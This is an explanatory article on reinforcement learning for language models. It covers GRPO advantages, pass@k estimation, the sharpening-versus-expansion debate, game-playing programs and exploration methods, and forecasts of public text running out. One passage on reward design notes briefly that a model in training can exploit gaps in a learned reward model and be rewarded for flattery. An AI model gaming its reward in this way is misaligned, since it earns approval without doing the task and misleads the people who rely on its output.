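# Reinforcement learning as a source of training signal when human text runs short, and whether it teaches models more than chains of thought

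## Learning from text and learning from reward

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It acquires most of its ability in pre-training, where it learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of human writing. The supply of that writing is finite. Since 2022 researchers have published forecasts of when the largest models will have used up the public part of it, and developers have looked for other sources of training signal. One candidate is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system attempts tasks, receives a reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Programs trained this way have surpassed strong human players at Go and Atari video games. Since 2024 AI companies have used RL on a large scale to train language models, mainly on mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a computer can check.

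How far RL can replace text as a source of training signal depends on what it adds to a model already trained on a great deal of text. RL may only make the model reliable at reasoning it could already produce occasionally, or it may lead the model to solutions it would almost never have written otherwise. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) still describes the question as "under active debate". Much of that debate is about how training on text and training with RL work, and how to count the problems a model can solve.

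### The signal in text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Pre-training compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in the document. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 4.6 for 1%, and 13.8 for one in a million. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the score of the true token and lower the scores of the others.

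Every position in a document supplies such a correction. A text of a thousand tokens gives about a thousand of them, and nobody has to label anything because the text already contains the correct next tokens. The correction raises the true token's score more when the model gave that token a lower probability. A worked proof can therefore move a model toward a trick it would never have tried on its own.

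*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared rewards based on the probability a model gives to the right answer with rewards based on the logarithm of that probability. Lowering the probability from 0.01 to 0 barely changes the first kind of reward but greatly reduces the second. Models trained on the logarithm kept some probability on every plausible answer, while models trained on plain probability, or with a program that marks answers right or wrong, seemed to make sharper predictions.

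In the dispute over RL, "base model" means the model just before the reward training under discussion, even if it has already had some fine-tuning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, for instance, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained mathematics models with purely pre-trained ones, but used instruction-tuned models as the starting point for code and visual reasoning.

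### One step of reward training

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) contrasts pre-training, which normally uses a fixed external dataset, with RL, in which the model learns from its own generations. The most relevant form here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose outcomes can be checked automatically.

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a competition problem with a known answer. The model then writes a group of rollouts, which are complete and independent attempts at the problem. Each token is a random draw from the model's probabilities, so the attempts differ. A rollout usually opens with a chain of thought, the reasoning text before the answer. A verifier then compares each rollout's final answer with the known one or, if the rollout is a program, runs a set of tests. In the usual set-up, which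 *F-GRPO* (2026) states formally, the reward depends only on whether the end result is correct. A muddled argument that reaches the right answer by luck therefore gets the same reward as a clear and correct one, and a sound argument gets no reward if a slip in the last line makes its answer wrong.

The alternative to a verifier is a learned reward model, a second network trained on human preferences or labels. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, recommends a verifier wherever one is available. A verifier gives the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run and doesn't reward flattery. A learned reward model is an approximation, with gaps that the model being trained can exploit. But a verifier needs a task with a checkable outcome, which open-ended helpfulness mostly lacks.

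The remaining steps turn the rewards into a change in the model. The aim is to raise the expected reward J, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is simply the chance that a rollout is correct. A verifier offers no slope to follow: an answer is right or wrong, and a slightly better wrong answer still scores 0. The policy gradient gets round this. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces rollout y, and r(y) for its reward. Then J is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all possible rollouts. The gradient of π(y), meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y). Substituting this gives

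∇J = average over the model's own rollouts of r(y) · ∇ log π(y).

The program can estimate an average of this kind by sampling rollouts, and it moves the parameters to make the rewarded ones more probable. It uses the same gradient, ∇ log π(y), that pre-training follows on a human document. In RL, however, the model writes the text and the reward sets its weight, which is one in pre-training.

Raw rewards make a noisy estimate, so practitioners subtract a baseline. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves the average direction unchanged, because probabilities must sum to one and no update can raise all of them together. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout did than expected. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the common RLVR algorithm, takes its baseline from the group itself:

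advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Older algorithms train a second network to predict the baseline, and GRPO saves that expense.

In a group of eight rollouts with two successes, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages must add up to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how the software calculates the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

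*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) expresses the advantage in terms of q, the fraction of correct rollouts in the group. Each success has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each failure −√(q/(1 − q)). With one success in eight rollouts, the success gets about +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With seven successes, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. When a group contains both outcomes, GRPO therefore gives the rarer one the larger advantage in absolute value.

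In the update, every token of a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Every token in the two correct attempts becomes more probable, whether it belongs to a useful step or an idle remark, and the tokens of the six failures become less probable. It takes many problems for training to separate habits that help from habits that happened to be present. GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and some recipes add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The program then draws the next prompts.

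### Groups without a signal

Suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. (The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the reward-driven part of the update is then a sum of terms weighted by zero, so the problem contributes nothing to it. The same happens when all eight succeed, because each reward minus the mean is 1 − 1 = 0. *RePO* (2025) reports this loss of signal both on tasks that are too easy and on tasks that are too hard. If the recipe includes a drift penalty, that term still acts, but it only pulls the model toward its reference.

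How often this happens depends on the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 85% at p = 2% and more than 99% at p = 0.1%. Text doesn't have this problem, because training on a document produces the largest updates for tokens to which the model gave low probability. A reward can only strengthen something the model has already done. Specialists call the problem hard exploration when a learner's ordinary attempts almost never earn any reward.

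The formula shows only that the reward on an unsolved problem cannot start the model learning to solve it. Practice on problems the model sometimes solves can still raise its success rate on one it has never solved, because all problems share one set of parameters. Later groups on the harder problem may then include a success. Researchers have also proposed remedies for all-failed groups, including small amounts of guidance from a stronger model.

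### Coverage and pass@k

Coverage is the amount of probability that a model already gives to correct solutions. For one problem it is the p used above, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Nobody can compute it by listing the correct solutions, which are far too many, so researchers estimate it by sampling and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds:

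pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 2% success rate on a problem usually fails in a single attempt. Over 256 attempts, the chance that it fails every time is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 is about 99%. The table shows pass@256 alongside the training signal for groups of eight.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with a usable signal | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 14.9% | 100% |
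| 50% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 2% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.3% |

In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, gave the estimator that later work has adopted. They drew n attempts per problem, where n is at least k, counted the c correct ones, and computed

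pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n on record, all turn out to be failures. The result is then averaged over the problems in the test.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed rate c/n into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate. The estimate is too low on average because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p. With 4 correct attempts out of 200 and k = 100, the simpler formula gives 86.7% and the unbiased one 93.9%. When n equals k, the unbiased estimate for a single problem can only be 0 or 1. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k they plotted, so this applies at the right-hand end of their curves.

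Codex can solve many programming problems that it fails on a single attempt. It solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Three of the problems that Chen and colleagues print had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. With a hundred samples, the first two are practically certain to be solved at least once, and the third has a 39% chance.

When pass@k is averaged over a test, the result at large k depends almost entirely on the hardest problems, because those with a moderate success rate reach 100% after a few dozen attempts, as *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains. For example, a base model might solve the two problems on a test at rates of 20% and 2%, and after RL the rates might be 90% and 0.01%. RL has then raised pass@1 from 11% to 45%, but the base model is ahead from nine attempts onward, and at k = 256 it scores nearly 100% against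 51% for the RL model. This reversal is called a pass@k crossover.

Pass@k also depends on how the evaluator samples. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best at a temperature (the setting for how random the draws are) of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a fair comparison has to consider the settings of both models. Guessing can also raise the score, especially at large k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition common in these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would score 0.1% at k = 1 and about 64% at k = 1,024. Models do not guess uniformly, but a correct number at large k is poor evidence of correct reasoning unless someone also inspects the chain of thought, as Yue and colleagues did by hand for part of their data. Guessing is much less likely to produce a program that passes a set of tests.

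### Two readings of what the reward does

According to the sharpening view, also called elicitation, RL teaches a model to produce good chains of thought reliably. The base model could already produce the successful solutions under ordinary sampling, but only rarely, and training makes them more frequent without adding new ones. If this view is right, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large k stays near the base model's value or falls below it. Pass@k can fall because the probabilities of all rollouts sum to one, so making some solutions more likely makes other rollouts less likely, and some of those may be rare correct ones.

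On the expansion reading, RL finds solutions that ordinary sampling from the base model almost never reaches. Pass@1 should rise here too, but the trained model should also keep its lead at large k and solve problems that the base model fails to solve in the same number of attempts.

A gain in pass@1, the measure most announcements of better reasoning report, is therefore compatible with both readings. The two readings predict different results only at large k, and only if the test is hard enough. If the base model already solves nearly every problem within a thousand attempts, the test can't detect expansion.

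Papers also differ in how strictly they define sharpening and expansion. Bansal and colleagues use averages over a whole test. They call a result sharpening if pass@1 improves while large-k pass@k barely changes or drops, and expansion if large-k pass@k improves. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and trained models question by question. A question counts as preserved if both models solve it at least once within the allowed number of attempts, as expansion if only the trained model does, and as shrinkage if only the base model does. This stricter count seems better suited to the dispute, because equal gains and losses cancel out in an average.

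The readings are also compatible within one training run. Yue and colleagues report that base models overtake their RL-trained versions at large k, but other experiments have had mixed results. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept rising. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems unsolved at 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. Bansal and colleagues got opposite results from the same pre-trained checkpoints, depending on whether they trained on worked solutions before RL, though they sampled only 32 attempts per problem.

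The cleaner question of whether RL makes possible what was impossible before has no useful answer, because softmax gives every token, and hence every finite text that the generation rules permit, a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k even uniform random tokens would produce the right solution. (For one particular text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance per attempt is 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰.) Probabilities are exactly zero only when the evaluator cuts off the least likely tokens during sampling, as many do, and those zeros reflect the sampling settings more than the model. In the strict sense, RL never adds a solution to a model, but it can raise a solution's probability from negligible to observable.

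Sampling cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one. Wu and colleagues note that if a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so when p is far below 1/n, all n attempts will usually fail. If 256 attempts all fail, a success rate as high as 1.2% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. After 8,192 failures, the limit is about 0.04%. Calling a problem "unsolved by the base model" therefore means only that the model did not solve it in the number of attempts made.

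Luck matters most close to that limit. A model with a 1/256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the same model makes two sets of 256 attempts, with no training in between, there is a 46% chance that it solves the problem in one set but not the other. A handful of newly solved problems is therefore weak evidence of expansion. To show expansion convincingly, a study needs many more newly solved problems than chance would produce, or problems that the base model failed in all k attempts and the trained model solves far more often than once in k.

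## Up to 2022: systems that learned from their own play, and games that defeated them

The hope that RL can keep improving models when human text runs out owes much to the game-playing programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2018. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argued in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that expert data is expensive, often unavailable, and may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems that learn from it. Learning from wins and losses has no such ceiling in principle, because the rules determine the winner even when no human would have chosen the moves.

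They also tested the idea by training two networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves of human players on an online Go server, and the other learned only from games against itself. The first was better at predicting expert moves, choosing the human move in 60.4% of positions, but the second became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, has a single neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). The network's parameters start at random values, so both outputs are useless at first.

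Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulated continuations of the game. Each simulation moves through the tree of positions already examined, picking the move with the highest Q + U at each one. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of simulations that have already tried it. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it and the program averages the result into Q for every move on the path.

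Moves that look good after this lookahead collect the most visits. The program converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, π, which usually favor much stronger moves than p does, and plays from those. In the final version, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about 75% of games.

When the game ends, the rules give a result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then reduces the loss

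(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term teaches the network to predict the winner. The second is the same kind of loss as in pre-training, with the search's preferred moves as the target where a language model has the next token of a human document. The network is therefore always imitating a player somewhat stronger than itself. Once it has improved, the next search starts from better guesses and produces stronger moves again.

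GRPO has nothing equivalent to AlphaGo Zero's search, so AlphaGo Zero's results are only indirect evidence of what such training can do for a language model.

Silver and colleagues say they built in the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. They also mixed random noise into P at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the program might try any legal move.

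### The match results

AlphaGo Zero first played AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, then played AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and also relied on handcrafted features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human data.

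In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They trained a separate network for each game with almost identical settings and stopped using rotations and reflections of the board, which chess and shogi don't allow. AlphaZero's opponents in chess and shogi, Stockfish and Elmo, were champion programs whose evaluation rules people had refined by hand.

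| Program | Self-play games in training | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

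Training for chess took nine hours, but it required 5,000 specialized chips used only to generate games. The 2017 matches allowed one minute per move. A year later, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarized a fuller evaluation that gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest.

The programs also found strategies that were not in the human record. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play previously unknown variations more often than the standard ones. It also learned about "ladders", a simple kind of capture that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

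### An opponent of matching strength

A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game, so the results give no hint about which moves were better. The all-failed group in the previous section has the same problem. Self-play avoids it because the same network plays both sides, and each game of Go produces one winner and one loser. Even random play gives the network examples of winning and losing positions.

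In self-play, the opponent also improves with the learner. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far, and a new network replaced it only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played against its latest version. In both cases, the games got harder about as fast as the program improved, so nobody had to design a sequence of exercises.

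Silver and colleagues describe the method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see the whole board. It also needs exact rules so that the search can work out where each move leads and who has won. A proof checker later provided such rules for AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. A single-player task has no opponent to adjust its difficulty, so the difficulty stays the same from the first attempt to the last.

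### Montezuma's Revenge

In 2015 the same laboratory had shown that one RL design could learn many Atari video games from the screen image and the score. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested their program, DQN, on 49 games and reported more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. DQN did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored at about the level of random play. The player must cross a building full of traps, collect keys and open doors, and the first level alone has 24 rooms.

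DQN explored by occasionally pressing a random button. This works when a few random presses can earn points, but in Montezuma's Revenge hundreds of precise actions can separate one reward from the next, and many mistakes are fatal. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a player pressing buttons at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

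A combination lock shows how quickly such a problem grows. Suppose the lock requires n choices between left and right, and opens only if all are correct. A random attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so opening the lock takes 2ⁿ tries on average. That is 1,024 tries for 10 choices, about a million for 20, and about 10³⁰ for 100. The rewards give no guidance until the lock first opens, and keeping a list of failed combinations only halves the average number of tries.

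The difficulty comes more from the reward than from the length. If the lock also showed the position of the first wrong choice, the learner could correct it after each attempt, and would open a 20-choice lock in 11 attempts on average and 21 at most.

More computing power helped somewhat with Montezuma's Revenge, because the first few rewards are rare but reachable. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) report in *Go-Explore* that standard RL programs reached at most 2,500 points with up to 22 billion frames of play, without finishing the first level. The average human score is 4,753. A classical tree search with direct access to the game did worse than the RL programs, scoring 0, because almost every continuation it could simulate ended without a point. In Go, by contrast, every simulated game that runs to the end has a winner.

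### Rewards for novelty

One remedy is to reward the learner for reaching unfamiliar situations by adding a bonus to the game's own reward, for example 1/√n for a state the learner has visited n times. Plain counting fails on video because screens rarely recur exactly. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar a new screen is from its resemblance to earlier ones. The best run with this method scored 6,600 and found 15 rooms.

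Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses two networks to measure how familiar a screen is. The first has fixed random parameters and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the player has visited. Its error is small on familiar screens and large on new ones, so the program uses that error as the bonus.

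The numbers are meaningless, but they have the advantage of depending only on the current screen. An earlier method rewarded errors in predicting the next screen, and a learner trained this way can get stuck in front of anything unpredictable, such as a television showing static. In the experiments, the test version of the game sometimes repeated the previous button press at random. The player trained this way stepped back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict which one it would end up in, and it averaged 400 points.

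Random network distillation averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus. Players that received only the bonus, with no reward from the game, still found more than half the rooms. But the method couldn't plan ahead. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last two doors block the exit. A player must save two keys for them by leaving easier doors shut and forgoing the points for opening those. These players did so only rarely and by accident. In Pitfall, where rewards are even sparser, the method found no positive reward.

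A bonus for novelty helps only where progress is visible. A new room looks different from an old one, and there are few rooms. On the combination lock, every sequence of choices is equally new, so the bonus would lead the learner to try all 2ⁿ of them.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that novelty bonuses fail for two reasons. The first, which they call detachment, is that the bonus for a place shrinks as the player revisits it, so a player that wanders away from a promising area may find no bonus left to draw it back, and may have forgotten the route. The second, derailment, is that the player keeps making random moves on the way back to a promising place. If a route needs 100 exact actions and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the player completes it in only 0.6% of attempts.

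Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached in a game. It repeatedly picks one, returns there, and only then explores at random, adding any new places it finds. The simulator lets it return directly by restoring a saved state of the game. The 2019 version shrank each screen to a gray image of 11 by 8 pixels and treated identical images as the same place. This exploration produces lists of button presses that work only if the game behaves exactly as before. In a second phase, a neural network practices from these recordings until it can play reliably when the game repeats some actions at random.

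Finding a solution and making it reliable are therefore separate steps here. For Montezuma's Revenge, the first phase used random actions from well-chosen starting points and needed no neural network.

The average score was 43,763. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues revised the method in *First return, then explore* (2020), and it reached 43,791, compared with a previous best of 11,618. When they defined places by the player's position, room, level and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Much of this increase came from human knowledge about which features of the game matter. On Pitfall, the version without such knowledge scored 6,954, slightly above the human average, while earlier methods had scored nothing under the same test conditions.

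Go-Explore also solved a task in which a simulated robot arm earned a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf, and it produced controllers that succeeded in 99% of trials. A standard RL algorithm found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did an algorithm with a novelty bonus that used the same definition of places as Go-Explore.

Restoring saved states is the most disputed part of the method, because the physical world can't be reset to a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues showed that a trained network can find its way back to earlier states instead. Returning is easy with text, since a program can save a partial chain of thought and continue from it. It is less clear how to tell which partial chains are alike, or which are worth returning to.

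### Starting from nothing

*The Era of Exploration* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a lower bound from Dann and Brunskill (2015) on how many episodes a learner needs when it starts without prior knowledge. The bound applies to the tabular setting, the simplest one, in which the learner keeps a separate entry for every action in every state and infers nothing from one state about another. In the worst case, the number of episodes must grow at least in proportion to the number of states, times the number of actions, times the square of the horizon (the number of steps in an episode), divided by the square of the acceptable error. Doubling the number of states therefore doubles the bound, and doubling the length of the episode quadruples it.

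For a language model, the state is the whole text so far and the action is the next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts. Jiang concludes that RL on language without prior information would be practically impossible.

The bound doesn't apply directly to neural networks, which generalize from one state to similar ones. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go after visiting a tiny fraction of the game's possible positions. But it had results to generalize from, because even its first random games had winners. A model that writes random tokens would have almost no successes to start from.

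Pre-training, which Jiang regards as exploration done in advance, changes these odds. A learner that already makes the right choice 90% of the time opens the 20-choice lock about once in eight attempts. With 100 choices, it succeeds about once in 38,000.

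## 2022 to 2024: forecasts that human text would run out

Pre-training can give a learner this head start only while there is enough text to train on. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and four colleagues working with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated when a single training run would use all the useful text that people have made public. The figures below come from their 2024 revision, which put the date between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

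### Why more computing power calls for more text

A developer with a bigger computing budget can train a larger model, use more text, or do both. The usual formula for the resulting loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other constants to past training runs. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Enlarging the model shrinks only the second term. If the text stays the same, the third term soon accounts for most of the loss above E, and further enlargement achieves little.

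Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) worked out how to divide a budget between the two. Their answer, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they trained, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the total compute is C = 6ND. Substituting N = D/20 gives

D = √(20C/6).

A hundred times more compute therefore requires ten times more text. For a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimated size of GPT-4's training, the formula gives about 13 trillion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year and web text by only 3%. At that rate of compute growth, the demand for text would double every year.

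Many developers use more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3 at close to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. If the leading models used five times the ratio, they would need √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much text for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that text would then run out about a year earlier.

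### The projection with its own numbers

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of text from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a large open archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These figures imply a stock of roughly 440 trillion tokens. Because each factor is uncertain, they drew the factors from probability distributions, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

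Much of the text on the web does little to improve a model. "Will we run out of data?" estimated from filtering experiments that developers could train on between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance.

Repetition works in the other direction. A model can go through the same text several times, and each pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) had estimated that repetition can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because the last gains would take an impractical number of epochs. With middling values of 20% for quality and 4 for repetition, the effective stock is

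510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 410 trillion tokens.

That is close to the 400 trillion tokens at which they project that training sets will catch up with the stock. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised study, estimates the stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2010. At that rate, they would reach 58 trillion tokens in 2026, 332 trillion in 2028 and 796 trillion in 2029, so demand would pass a stock of 400 trillion during 2028. With a stock of 100 trillion and the fastest growth consistent with the data (a factor of three a year), that would happen in 2026. With a stock of 1,000 trillion and the slowest growth (a factor of 1.9 a year), it would happen in 2031. The published forecast gives equal weight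 to a second projection, which applies the square-root rule to expected computing budgets and has growth slowing after about 2030.

The result depends little on the size of the stock. At 2.4-fold annual growth, twice as much text would last less than ten months longer. Private messages and closed social media might raise the raw stock to 3,000 trillion tokens, but that would add only about a year and a half, and using them would be a grave breach of privacy. Hiring people to write isn't promising either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

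### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text, or mixing in program code, can make up for losing up to 75% of the text. Four passes over the remaining quarter restore the original token count, but further passes add less and less. Their formula treats repeated text as equivalent to a smaller amount of fresh text, and it never predicts that another pass does harm.

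In practice, repeating text too many times can make a model worse. Kim and colleagues trained models on just 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute, and after too many epochs the loss on unseen text began to rise. The models were overfitting, which means memorizing their training text at the expense of patterns that apply to other text. Enlarging the model also caused overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen such runs too, but left most of them out when they fitted their formula.

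Much stronger weight decay solved a good part of the problem. Weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly at each training step, which discourages memorizing. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss fell steadily as models grew, toward a projected limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. Ensembling, which averages the predictions of separately trained models, worked even better. Three models of 300 million parameters each were enough to beat that limit.

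Kim and colleagues estimate that combining larger models with larger ensembles could match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. The standard recipe already repeats its data, so this saving comes on top of the 2028 forecast's allowance for repetition. If the saving held for the largest models, it would postpone exhaustion by almost two years at the historical growth rate. That is far from certain, because the experiments used 200 million tokens, one fifty-thousandth of a 10-trillion-token training set, though they do predict from fitted curves that the saving persists at larger sizes.

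Work in 2026 has turned to the more realistic case in which compute is plentiful but limited. Lovelace and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for overfitting to the loss formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ.

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of epochs. The last term is zero for a single epoch, grows with more epochs or a larger model, and shrinks with more text.

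In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that recipes built on this formula stop improving at modest amounts of compute. On 100 million tokens, the loss fell to 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, then rose as compute increased. The recipes used the same weight decay and learning rate at every size and trained only one model. When Baron and colleagues adjusted both settings with scale and added ensembles, the loss was 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and below 3.20 at 10²⁰. The lower of these losses corresponds to about 16% more probability on the correct next token, as a geometric average, than the old minimum. Extra compute can therefore replace some missing text, though here a tenfold increase lowered the loss by less than 0.1.

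### Sutskever's finite fuel

The shortage became widely known through a talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. In *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Dastin (2024) quotes him saying that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because "we have but one internet". According to The Decoder, he spoke of "peak data" and compared training data to fossil fuel.

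The comparison describes the limited supply of text better than it describes how developers use text. Burning oil destroys it, whereas text can be reused to train the next model. But copying a file adds no knowledge, as The Decoder points out, and a model that has already learned from a document gains little by seeing it again. If the supply of new text ran out, training sets would stop growing, and the improvement that growth used to bring would end. Sutskever mentioned several ways forward, including models that generate new data and models that evaluate several answers before choosing one.

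Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains its own models, went further and claimed that AI training had already used up "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" (TRT World, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*). The 2024 estimates don't support this claim if it means all public text, since the largest disclosed training sets were a small fraction of the indexed web. The claim is more plausible if it means only the text that is easiest to get. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of it is good enough to train on, that is 13 to 52 trillion tokens, and Meta reported using 15 trillion for Llama 3.

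### Where the shortage stands in late 2026

The 2024 study is still the usual reference for the size of the stock. Baron and colleagues cite it in October 2026, although they give the forecast date as 2026, the early end of its range. It is harder to establish how much text the leading models use, because OpenAI and Google did not publish the sizes of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and outsiders had to infer them from estimates of compute. The figure of 58 trillion tokens for 2026 is also a projection, which assumes that developers kept enlarging their training runs at the same rate as before.

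In 2025 an article in the online publication Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reported that companies no longer saw enough return from scaling up pre-training. Earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. If training sets grow more slowly, the date when human text runs out can move later even while pre-training contributes less to progress.

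TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report from July 2026, describes AI companies buying used books in orders of between 1,000 and a million copies. A million books of 100,000 words each come to about 125 billion tokens, or little more than 1% of a 10-trillion-token training set, so companies buying on this scale are probably looking for better text rather than more of it.

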